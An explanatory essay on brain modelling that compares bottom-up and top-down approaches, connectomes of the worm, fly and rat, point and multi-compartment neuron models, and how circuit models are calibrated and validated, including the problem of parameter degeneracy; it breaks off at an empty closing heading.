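# Bottom-up and top-down modelling of the brain: which models should be validated first

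## Brain models and the question of what to check first

A brain model is a set of equations, usually run as a computer program, that represents nerve cells and the connections between them. Neuroscientists use these models to work out how the activity of many cells produces perception, movement or memory, and to predict what happens when some of those cells fail. They disagree about which brains to model first and in how much detail.

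The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research programme, built a detailed model of 4.2 million nerve cells, or neurons, from the cortex (the outer layer of the brain) of a rat. Nobody has yet built a model that reproduces the whole behaviour of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research centre in Seattle, reported that basic models cover nearly all the neurons of the worm and the fruit fly. These models reproduce some of what the animals do.

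The rat model and the difficulties with the worm can be interpreted in different ways when deciding what to do next. The rat model may show that the methods for assembling large circuits already work, so that research on mammals need not wait for the worm. Alternatively, a model of millions of neurons may deserve little trust while the same approach falls short on a few hundred. Or the worm may be unusually hard to model, because it is hard to record and its neurons signal differently from a rat's, in which case trouble with it would be weak evidence about mammals. Choosing between these interpretations takes some knowledge of what goes into a model neuron, where its numbers come from and what experimenters can measure in each animal.

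### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron receives signals from other cells, mostly on a tree of branches called dendrites, and sends out its own along a thin fibre called the axon. Its outer membrane has a voltage across it, and the inside is negative at rest. Protein pores in the membrane, called ion channels, open and close to control the flow of charged atoms such as sodium, potassium and calcium, and this flow changes the voltage. In most mammalian neurons, once the voltage passes a threshold, sodium channels open in a runaway process and the voltage shoots up. Potassium channels then bring it down again. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon.

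At the far end, the spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another neuron, and triggers the release of a neurotransmitter. This chemical crosses a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide and opens ion channels on the other side. Some synapses push the receiving neuron towards its threshold and others hold it back. Neurons also influence each other through gap junctions, which let current pass directly between two cells. Neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins, can spread beyond the synapse and change how neurons respond for seconds or hours.

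In the worm, by contrast, only a few neurons seem to spike, and many of the others signal with smoothly graded voltages.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one image to the next. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, the worm's, in 1986, after about fifteen years of work that included tracing neurons by hand. Software now does most of the tracing and people correct its errors. A map of the 139,255 neurons in a female fruit fly's brain followed in 2024. In September 2026 another group published the connectome of a male's complete central nervous system, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a news report for China Science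 Daily. The report cautions that a connectome shows how a nervous system is organised but not how it works. Electron microscopes capture little about the molecules at a synapse, which help determine the synapse's strength.

The animals in this debate differ enormously in how many neurons they have. Most of the figures below come from *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field. It lists 300 neurons for the worm, though the more usual count is 302.

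| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once, cell by cell | Connectome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About half | Whole nervous system, several individuals |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | 70,000–80,000, about once a second | Whole brain imaged; correction of the tracing under way in 2025 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, both sexes |
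| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million, all in the cortex | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, partly corrected |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 with one probe, during surgery | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, barely corrected |

### Two kinds of model neuron

Most models of spiking circuits use one of two kinds of model neuron. The point neuron ignores the cell's shape and treats it as a single spot with one voltage. Its commonest form is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

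τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R I(t)

V is the voltage across the membrane, and dV/dt is its rate of change. I(t) is the current flowing in at time t, from synapses or from an electrode. R is the resistance of the membrane, so R times I is the rise in voltage that a steady current would eventually produce. E is the resting voltage, and the term −(V − E) is the leak, which pulls V back to E when the current stops. The time constant τ sets how fast V responds. When V reaches a threshold, θ, the program registers a spike, passes it on to the neurons downstream and resets V to E.

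Suppose a point neuron has a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50 and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If the input current times the membrane resistance (R times I) equals 19 millivolts, the voltage levels off one millivolt below the threshold and the neuron never fires. At 25 millivolts, it fires every 32 milliseconds, or about 31 times a second. Point neurons are widely used in very large simulations because they need only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations for each millisecond of simulated time. However, the model has no ion channels or branches, and in this basic form it cannot produce the rapid bursts of spikes common in real neurons.

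A multi-compartment model represents a neuron's shape by dividing its branches into short segments, each with its own voltage. Within a segment, current flows through ion channels according to equations of the type that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out in 1952 from the giant axon of the squid. Sodium and potassium channels open and close at rates that depend on the voltage, and this produces the spike without a separate rule. Current also flows between neighbouring segments, so a signal that arrives on a distant branch reaches the cell body late and weakened, and a branch can produce a local spike that does not spread to the rest of the cell. Some models use two to five compartments, and others use thousands. Even one compartment of this type can take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond. The Blue Brain Project built its rat cortex out of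 multi-compartment neurons.

Which kind is good enough? Nobody knows in general, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as a matter for experiment.

### Why even a small circuit has thousands of parameters

A parameter is a number in a model that someone must measure or fit, such as the time constant of a neuron or the strength of a synapse. The integrate-and-fire neuron above has four (τ, R, E and θ), so 302 neurons have about 1,200. The worm's original connectome adds roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which brings the total to about 6,800 if each has its own strength. This count is for the crudest spiking model of the smallest animal in the table, and it excludes muscles, neuropeptides and learning. Detailed neuron models need far more parameters. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates hundreds or more for a single model neuron with a few synapses, and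 often millions for the most detailed kind.

Modellers shorten the list of unknown values by making assumptions, for instance that all cells of one type share the same channels. They fit the rest by adjusting the values until the model's activity resembles recorded activity. This can mislead them, because different values can produce the same spike rate. The neuron in the example fired 31 times a second with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a current worth 25 millivolts, and it fires at the same rate with 29 milliseconds and 30 millivolts. Modellers could not tell which pair of values was right from a recording of the spike rate alone.

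Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 survey, uses this to explain why there is still no worm model. A single computer chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so computing power has not been the obstacle for decades. Schons argues that the obstacle is a lack of data for setting the parameters. This is a reply to critics who cite the missing worm model against the whole field, and Schons has an interest in the answer, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. The argument also applies to the rat model, since running millions of neurons is a feat of computing and assembly but does not show that their parameters are right.

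### Recording and controlling neurons

Electrodes give the most precise recordings. In the patch-clamp method, an experimenter seals a glass pipette against the membrane of one neuron and measures the current through the membrane more than ten thousand times a second. The method can measure the current through a single ion channel, but it suits only one cell or a handful at a time. Arrays of metal contacts on a thin probe record spikes from hundreds to a few thousand cells at once, but only from cells close to the probe.

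Calcium imaging covers far more neurons. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, and a microscope films the resulting flash. But the method is slow. One widely used version of the protein takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its brightness and about 150 to lose half of it again, so several spikes can blur into a single flash. Microscopes that scan a whole volume may also return to each neuron only a few times a second or less. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond to the membrane voltage itself, can catch single spikes. One group has used it to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in larval zebrafish at more than 200 frames a second, though with data from only one fish.

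Nearly complete recordings come only from small or transparent animals, because both imaging methods need light to get in and out of the brain, and brain tissue scatters light. The best microscopes can image individual cells to a depth of roughly 1 to 1.3 millimetres. That covers the upper part of a mouse's cortex but not most of its brain, which has a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. Filling the rest with electrodes would destroy the tissue. A zebrafish larva has a transparent brain of about 0.08 cubic millimetres, and the worm's body is only a twentieth of a millimetre thick.

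Even small brains are hard to record in full. The fruit fly's brain contains air-filled breathing tubes that scatter light. Schons describes how the worm's head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second while the body coils, which makes software lose track of which glowing dot is which neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording in any animal that captured more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once with single-cell resolution.

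Recordings show which neurons are active together, but not whether one drives the other or a third drives both. Experimenters have to intervene to tell these cases apart. With optogenetics, they give chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive channel or pump, then use light to switch those neurons on or off. Randi and colleagues used this method on the worm. They stimulated neurons in the head one after another, recorded the others by calcium imaging and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because some signals travel outside the synapses. This is sobering for modellers, since the worm has the longest-studied wiring diagram of any animal.

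### Two meanings of "neural network"

In writing about brain models, "neural network" usually means a group of connected biological neurons. In computing, it means an artificial neural network, a program made of simple connected units. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on the result. Training adjusts those strengths, or weights, until the program does its task well. The units are named after neurons but have little else in common with them, and most have no membrane voltage, ion channels or spikes.

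Both meanings can appear in one abstract. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) describes connectomes as maps of biological neural networks, then uses the worm's connectomes as the wiring of artificial ones. On the test tasks, networks of the same size with randomised wiring often did better than those with the worm's own. This is weak evidence about the worm, because its neurons differ from the artificial units and it faces different tasks. But it does suggest that a wiring diagram gives no general advantage without the cells it originally connected.

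*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fruit fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the simulated animal walked much like a real fly. The researchers built it as a warning that realistic behaviour alone does not show that the biology inside a model is correct.

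### Three places to start

Some neuroscientists want to build detailed models of mammalian circuits now, from measured ion channels, neurons and synapses, and correct them as better data arrive. Others begin with a behaviour or mental function and look for a mechanism that could produce it, usually in a model that deliberately leaves out most biological detail. A third group wants to model a small nervous system first, such as a worm's, and check it closely against the living animal before applying the methods to larger brains.

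In practice people mix these approaches. Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, recommend detailed work on the worm, larval zebrafish and fruit fly, along with developing tools to map and simulate mammalian brains.

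## What "bottom-up", "top-down" and "simpler" mean

When the three camps argue about where to start, they tend to confuse at least four choices that a modeller has to make. The modeller must decide whether to work up from measured parts or down from a behaviour, how much biological detail to keep, how large a nervous system to model, and at what level to check the result. That level could be the voltage of one cell, the activity of a circuit or the movements of an animal. The Blue Brain Project's model was bottom-up, detailed and large, so "bottom-up" is easily taken to mean all three.

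### Direction and detail

Gerstner, Sprekeler and Deco, in *Theory and Simulation in Neuroscience* (2012), classified brain models by complexity and, separately, by whether they are bottom-up or top-down. They defined bottom-up modelling as using knowledge of a lower level, such as the properties of ion channels, to explain something at a higher level, such as the spike. They defined top-down modelling as starting from a known brain function, such as working memory, and deducing how neurons or groups of neurons would have to behave to produce it.

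Both bottom-up and top-down modelling can produce either a simple model or a detailed one. For example, theorists have built a very simple model from the bottom up. They first reduced the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley neuron to the integrate-and-fire neuron, then replaced thousands of these neurons with one quantity, the number of spikes the group fires in a short window. This replacement works because each neuron receives input from so many others that only their average matters.

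Research on memory proceeded top-down. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that a concept corresponds to a group of neurons with strong connections to one another, so that activity in part of the group activates the rest. Theorists modelled this with networks of on-off units and calculated that a network of 10,000 units could store about 1,000 random patterns, and that doubling the number of units would double the number of patterns. They later added sparse connections, separate inhibitory neurons and spikes.

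Researchers who agree on direction can also disagree about detail. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, mentions a public dispute between Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, and Dharmendra Modha, who led a rival project called SyNAPSE. Both wanted to reverse-engineer the mammalian brain, but they disagreed about how detailed a valid simulation has to be. Limited computing power forces some trade-off between detail and size. By 2012, according to Gerstner and colleagues, the largest simulations had reached 100 billion integrate-and-fire neurons but only about a million multi-compartment ones.

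Sometimes the two directions meet. Psychologists have long described quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model:

dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the evidence gathered so far, v is the average rate at which it builds up, and s dW is random noise. The person chooses one option when x reaches an upper boundary and the other when it reaches a lower one. The model fits people's reaction times well, but it is hard to say what v or the boundaries correspond to in the brain. Other researchers built networks of spiking neurons in which two groups inhibit each other, and chose parameters that made the networks decide as animals do. Theorists then showed that the millions of equations in such a network reduce to two, and under certain conditions to one, which is the drift-diffusion model. Under those conditions, the psychologists' top-down equation and the largely bottom-up network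 describe the same process.

### Several meanings of the same words

Other writers draw the line differently. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) uses "top-down" for the approach of cognitive science, which breaks a mental ability into component computations without having to account for brain data. It uses "bottom-up" for computational neuroscience, which shows how interacting neurons could carry out such components. This is close to the 2012 definition, but the paper also applies "bottom-up" to any work that moves from experimental data towards theory. That includes decoders, which are programs that predict from a brain scan what a person was looking at, although they contain no model neurons and cannot themselves recognise images.

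Boyden and Kording, in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), complain that neuroscience is still mostly top-down, meaning that researchers observe an effect, then propose a hypothesis about it and test it. So one pair of authors can call computational neuroscience bottom-up while another calls neuroscience top-down, without necessarily disagreeing about what researchers do in the laboratory.

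The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994) that "bottom-up" and "top-down" can describe either a method of research or a feature of the thing under study. Understanding speech, for example, is partly bottom-up, since it depends on the sound that arrives, and partly top-down, since it depends on what the listener knows and expects. Dennett's example of too much top-down processing is a speech-recognition system that engineers attached to a chess program and demonstrated to a general. When the general cleared his throat, the computer interpreted the sound as "Pawn to King-4". Whether a process is bottom-up or top-down doesn't determine how a scientist should model it, and a researcher could build a model of top-down listening from the bottom up.

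Dennett compared the top-down method to ordinary engineering, which starts with what the client wants and works down to the parts, with revisions along the way. For him, working bottom-up means specifying many small elements and finding out what they do together. This is broader than the 2012 definition, because the elements need not be measured. His examples include the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. But in the dispute over brain modelling, bottom-up modellers base their case on measurement.

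### Marr's three levels

Many top-down modellers take their method from David Marr, a vision scientist whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982. Marr held that a full account of a system such as vision must explain what the system computes and why (the computational level), what procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and how that procedure is physically carried out (the implementational level).

Finding the edges in an image, which Marr studied with Ellen Hildreth, shows the difference. At the computational level, the system marks places where brightness changes sharply, which is useful because objects tend to have borders there. At the algorithmic level, Marr and Hildreth proposed blurring the image, measuring how the brightness curves at each point and marking where this measure changes sign. For example, a row of points might have brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. Adding the brightness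 of a point's two neighbours and subtracting twice its own gives 40 at the third point and −40 at the fourth, so the edge lies between them.

At the implementational level, Marr and Hildreth turned to a relay station between the eye and the cortex. Some cells there respond to a spot brighter than its surroundings and others to a darker one. If one of each kind is active at neighbouring points, an edge runs between them, and another cell could detect the edge by firing only when both are active. Zednik, in the handbook chapter *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, calls this last step entirely speculative. Marr and Hildreth inferred it from what the task needed, without evidence that the cells worked this way.

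Top-down work goes down Marr's list in order. Marr's reason was that a procedure is easier to understand from the problem it solves than from the hardware that runs it. In Dennett's summary, Marr thought it hopeless to begin with neurons and build up, because the modeller would miss the overall structure among the details. But many procedures can compute the same function, so knowing the function isn't enough to identify the procedure. Extra behavioural data can narrow the choice. In a comparison that Zednik describes, only one of three procedures for sorting objects into categories reproduced the way people's categories depend on the order in which they see the examples. Behaviour is still weak evidence about the hardware, since a model built on a worm's connectome walked like a fly.

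Another objection, which Dennett credits to the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran among others, is that Marr's method assumes that the brain has a function one can specify in advance and performs it optimally. Evolution sets no goals in advance. It also sometimes keeps a side effect that happens to help, so one part can end up with several jobs, whereas human engineers keep subsystems apart to avoid side effects. Dennett thought this a good reason to supplement top-down analysis with bottom-up work. But a part with several jobs is also hard to interpret from below, so the objection does not show that building up from neurons will succeed.

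Marr's levels are kinds of question rather than sizes of brain structure, so a researcher can ask all three about a single neuron. In 1989 William Newsome and colleagues found that the firing of single cells in a monkey's cortex tracked the animal's judgements about moving dots. They proposed that each cell solves the same detection problem as the whole monkey. That proposal is about what a cell computes, so it belongs to Marr's top level even though it concerns a very small part of the brain.

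### A simpler animal or a simplified model

"Validate simpler systems first" can mean two things. It can mean starting with a small nervous system, such as the worm's, because experimenters can map it completely and record much of it, though the lessons may not carry over to mammals. It can also mean starting with a simplified model of a brain of any size, because researchers can understand the model and find out why it fails, though it may leave out something that matters. Irvine argues in *Simulation in computational neuroscience* that a near-replica of a complex system is almost as hard to understand as the system itself. But the same chapter reports the theorist Haim Sompolinsky's view that simplified models of local circuits are unlikely to scale up to higher mental abilities, partly because they ignore the chemicals that alter how neurons respond.

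A small animal can need a complicated model, and a simple model can be enough for a large animal if the question is narrow. The standard drift-diffusion model of a person's choice has about four parameters: the drift rate, the distance between the boundaries, the starting point and the time spent seeing and responding. The crudest spiking model of the whole worm has about 6,800. Leaving out biology doesn't always make a model small, either. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, compares Centaur, an artificial neural network that predicts human behaviour in psychology experiments, to a map larger than its kingdom, because it has more connections than the nervous system of a worm or fly.

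The table below combines two of the four choices, direction and size, and gives a real project for each combination. OpenWorm, an open-science project, is the small bottom-up case. Its contributors adjust their model's parameters to match published electrical recordings, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation. The small top-down case is a model that Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery published in 2010. They started with the worm's habit of steering towards salt and looked for a minimal circuit that could do it, leaving out the interneurons between the worm's sensory and motor neurons.

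| | Small nervous system | Large brain |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | OpenWorm: the worm's body and neurons, from its connectome and electrical recordings | Blue Brain: part of the rat's cortex, from measured cells and synapses |
| Top-down | Izquierdo and Lockery: a minimal circuit for steering towards salt | Spaun: simplified versions of several human brain areas, which together perform eight tasks |

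So a person can favour building from the bottom up and still want to start small. Boyden and Kording, for example, want to simulate brains from measured parts, beginning with the worm and moving on to the zebrafish, the mouse and perhaps the human. Blue Brain also builds from the bottom up, but it uses a different animal. Evidence that bottom-up building works in principle would support both programmes, so it would not help anyone choose between them.

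### Measured wiring with fitted parameters

The definitions come under strain when a model combines a measured connectome with parameters fitted to a behaviour. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built one of the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuits, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron is a leaky point neuron that does not spike, as many of the real ones do not. The input that cell i receives from cell j is:

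σ × α × N × max(0, V)

N is the number of synapses from j to i, counted in the connectome, and V is the voltage of cell j. The sign σ, which makes the connection excitatory or inhibitory, comes from data on the cells' neurotransmitters and receptors. Nobody had measured α, the strength of a single synapse. The researchers assumed that α is the same for every connection between the same two cell types, and that cells of one type share a time constant and resting voltage. This left 734 unknown numbers, while a model without the connectome would have had over a million.

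They set these numbers by training the model to estimate how things move in video clips. The training used no recordings of neurons, so they could use recordings to check the model. Across the ten best of 50 trained models, the typical response correctly showed whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types where experimenters knew the answer. The models also picked out the fly's known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells. The models needed both the detailed wiring and the training to predict activity well. With the real wiring but random parameters, they got the light and dark preferences right but did poorly on the direction of motion. Trained models that had only a coarse map of which cell types connect to which predicted activity poorly.

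The model's wiring is bottom-up, since it comes from measured parts, but its 734 parameters are top-down, because they come from an assumption about what the circuit is for. It seems best to label each ingredient separately and call the model as a whole mixed. The labels matter in practice because a modeller learns little from checking a model against the function that set its parameters. Comparing this model with the recordings was a much harder test.

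Mixed models of the worm raise the same difficulty. In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, Izquierdo and Beer (2013) extended the salt-steering model with wiring from the connectome. They kept only short, well-connected paths between the salt-sensing neurons and the neck, which left two classes of interneuron. They ran an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies parameter values and keeps the better ones, until the simulated worm could find salt. Of 100 runs, 27 produced circuits good enough to study, and these did not all work in the same way. Zednik classifies the model as bottom-up, although the algorithm chose the strengths of its connections, and even whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, to produce the behaviour.

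It is also hard to tell how much of a mixed model's success comes from its wiring. *FlyHack* (2026) trained ordinary artificial neural networks, with between 8,161 and about a million parameters, on the fly model's motion task to see which conclusions about the fly model still hold when the comparison changes. But these networks lack the fly model's feedback loops and learned time constants as well as its wiring, so a difference in results would not isolate the effect of the wiring.

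*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) combines bottom-up and top-down modelling in a more unusual way. The researchers took the wiring of a male fly's nervous system, relearned the strength of every connection, and trained one version to do addition and another to handle simple English descriptions of events. The wiring was measured, but flies do neither task, so the tasks cannot stand in for the real circuit's function the way motion detection can. The researchers caution that success at these tasks does not show that the biological arrangement of the connections matters.

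## What it takes to validate a model of a neural circuit

Modellers in all three camps need to build a model with one set of data and check it against another, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with their fly model. They also need to check, as a separate step, that the program works.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. The integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier should fire every 32 milliseconds when its input is equivalent to 25 millivolts. A program that uses coarse time steps of 10 milliseconds would make it fire every 30 milliseconds instead, and a programmer could find this error without looking at a real neuron.

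Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until it matches chosen data, while validation means checking the model against data that was not used to build or calibrate it.

Modellers are getting much better at calibration. *Jaxley*, a paper about software for fitting detailed neuron models, describes a network whose middle layer consists of 64 neurons with the branching shapes of real cells from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory. The researchers adjusted about 106,000 parameters so the network could classify images of handwritten digits. Nobody thinks hippocampal cells do this in an animal, so the exercise mainly shows how flexible a detailed model is. With that many parameters, a modeller can make a wrong model match a lot of data.

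Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, takes three kinds of validity from the modelling theorist Bernard Zeigler. A model is replicatively valid if it reproduces data the modeller already had, predictively valid if it matches new data, and structurally valid if its workings correspond to those of the real system. Calibration can provide only replicative validity. Miłkowski holds that a model must be structurally valid to explain anything.

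### Simulation and emulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom similarly distinguished simulation from emulation in their 2008 roadmap for reproducing whole brains on computers, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt their definitions. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes at a stated level of detail. For example, an emulation at the level of spikes has to produce the right spikes through the right causes, but it can leave out individual ion channels.

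Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one.

An emulation can have the right kinds of parts but the wrong numbers, and so be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as a separate measurement.

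### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test of a circuit model checks each part separately. Researchers inject the same current into a real neuron and its model, and the two should fire alike. Even if every part passes, the model circuit can still behave wrongly, because its behaviour also depends on how the parts connect.

A slightly harder test compares the model's overall activity with the real circuit's, such as the average spike rate or the rhythm in which groups of cells fire. But many different circuits produce the same averages, so a match doesn't show that the model has the right circuit. And if the modeller calibrated the model on those averages, we would expect it to match them.

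Predicting held-out activity is harder still. The modeller calibrates the model on some recordings and checks it against others. A good result is stronger evidence for the model when the held-out data differ more from the calibration data. Predicting the next minute of a recording from the minutes before it is easier than predicting the activity of neurons left out of the calibration or the response to a new kind of stimulus.

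In a perturbation test, researchers silence, stimulate or remove a part in both the model and the real system and compare the effects. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* shows why such tests are useful. It compares artificial neural networks fitted to recordings from the cortex. A standard network best matched held-out recordings of normal activity, but it predicted poorly what happened when experimenters used light to perturb particular types of cell. A network with built-in biological constraints, including which types of cell connect to which, matched normal activity less well but perturbed activity better. Neither network was trained on perturbed trials. Choosing between them on held-out normal activity alone would have meant picking the one that was worse at predicting the effects of an intervention.

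The most demanding test puts the model in a real or simulated body, where the senses drive the neurons and the neurons drive the movements. Errors can build up because each movement changes the next sensory input. But a worm connectome has been made to walk like a fly, so this test is strong only for a model that has also passed the other tests.

The virtual flies that people posted online in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's connectome, are another warning. In one video, a fly played Beat Saber, a rhythm game. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reports that the fly's maker had overtrained it on a single track. It could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

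A broader set of tasks would expose a trick like that. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose measuring a brain emulation by how closely its behaviour matches the original person's across a comprehensive range of skills. An emulation and a very good simulation would still get the same score, so researchers have to observe or interfere with the internal activity to tell them apart.

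### Degeneracy

Suppose that neurons A and B always fire together, at 10 spikes a second each, and together drive an output of 40. A modeller assumes that the output is a weighted sum of the two firing rates and tries to find the weights. Weights of 3 and 1 fit (30 + 10 = 40), but so do weights of 1 and 3 (10 + 30 = 40).

Suppose neurons A and B always fire at the same rate, and a model predicts a circuit's output as the weighted sum of their rates. If both fire at 10 spikes a second and the output is 40, the weights could be 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. Both versions of the model predict an output of 80 if the neurons speed up to 20 spikes a second, so both would pass a test on held-out activity. But if an experimenter silences A while B fires at 10, the output falls to 10 if the weights are 3 and 1, and to 30 if they are 1 and 3. As long as the two neurons fire together, only a perturbation can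 show which version is right.

Different circuits or parameter settings can produce the same activity, a property neuroscientists call degeneracy. It can badly mislead modellers. *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (2020) simulated two groups of neurons in which each group connected only to the other. Inferring the connections from the activity gave nearly the opposite answer, two groups with almost no connections between them. This happened because the groups' activity was so similar that input from one looked just like input from the other.

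The best-known demonstration of degeneracy comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker, a cell called LP and a group of cells called PY fire bursts of spikes in turn. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) models this circuit as three cells connected by seven inhibitory synapses.

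They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP cell and six of the PY cell, all of which behaved like real cells isolated from the rest of the circuit. Each of the three synapses onto the PY cell could have one of six strengths, and each of the other four could have one of five. The strengths ran from zero to a level that almost fixes the receiving cell's voltage. The number of possible circuits is therefore:

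5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

Simulating all of the circuits took several months. The cells fired in the right order in 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 per cent. The other 80 per cent failed even though every cell in them had passed an individual test.

Prinz and colleagues then took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. They kept only the circuits that fell within the lobsters' normal range on all 15, which left 452,516, or 2.2 per cent. These circuits included all 150 combinations of model cells. Six of the seven synapses could still have any of the strengths tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was weak in 99.9 per cent of the remaining circuits, as it is in the living animal.

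Narrowing the target further constrained the synapses surprisingly little. Prinz and colleagues picked out 633 circuits that came within 10 per cent of one chosen circuit on every feature, and most synapses still varied in strength from zero to the maximum across this group.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can adequately reveal how real circuits are built. Their doubt seems fair, since the database shows only what could work. The evidence about living animals came from measurements. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, reports that properties measured in identified crab neurons, such as the density of a given ion channel, vary two- to sixfold between animals.

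These differences show only when the circuit is under stress. When Marder and colleagues warmed crab ganglia from 7 to 23 degrees Celsius, the rhythm sped up but kept its pattern in nearly all of them. At higher temperatures the rhythm broke down differently in each animal. Heat plays the same role here as silencing does in the example of neurons A and B.

Differences between healthy crabs also complicate perturbation tests. One crab would fail as a model of another if the test required both to respond identically to heat. A modeller who simulates heating should therefore check whether the model breaks down within the range seen in real crabs, unless the model is meant to represent one particular crab.

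### Why averaging across animals can fail

Suppose that a signal passes through two synapses in a row, and that an animal stays healthy only if the pair amplifies the signal fourfold. One healthy animal has synapses with gains of 1 and 4, and another has gains of 4 and 1. A modeller who averages measurements from both animals gets gains of 2.5 and 2.5, which combine to 6.25, so the model fails even though every measurement was correct.

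The average fails because the gains multiply. In the example of neurons A and B, the effects add, so the average of the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), which is (2, 2), still produces the right output of 40. But silencing A in the averaged model leaves an output of 20, which is wrong for both animals.

Marder describes a case with more realistic neurons. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch and colleagues searched 2,000 model neurons and found 164 that fired a single spike and then stayed at a raised voltage for a while. The strengths of their sodium and potassium currents varied widely. When the researchers built a neuron from the average values, it fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

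A modeller can run into the same trouble without averaging. Experimenters often measure one type of ion channel by blocking the others with drugs, then use a fresh cell for the next type because many of these drugs do not wash out fully. The numbers in a model neuron may therefore come from cells that reached the same behaviour in different ways, as Saska and Nowotny (2016) point out in *Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons*. In the example of the two synapses, a modeller who took each gain from a different animal could end up with 1 and 1 or with 4 and 4, for a combined gain of 1 or 16.

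Any model that pools data from many animals faces this risk, not just large mammalian models. Even the worm's original connectome combines data from several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data on structure and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare, and they want experimenters to collect more.

Modellers can also assemble a circuit from pooled measurements and then recalibrate it as a whole so that the parts work together. Recalibration uses some of the data they could have kept for validation. The resulting circuit is one that some animal could have, but it may not match any of the animals they measured.

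### What a connectome leaves open

A connectome removes much of this freedom, as it did in the fly model, but it does not show how strongly each neuron responds to input or how easily it becomes active.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much error the remaining unknowns allow. They used a simulated network, the teacher, in place of a brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its individual neurons. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real flies, one from a circuit for movement in the larva and the other from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

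With recordings from only a few neurons, the student predicted the activity of the others well above chance. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, and not on the size of the network. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is mostly a mixture of three patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons could be enough to predict much of the rest, and the theory can be used to estimate which ones to record first. Without the connectome, the student failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

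This is encouraging for modelling large brains, where experimenters can record only a small share of the neurons. But the student was the same kind of network as the teacher, whereas a real brain contains much that its model leaves out. Real connectomes are also less informative, because modellers have to infer whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly, as the review *Connectomes* explains.

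### Untestable, or testable only weakly?

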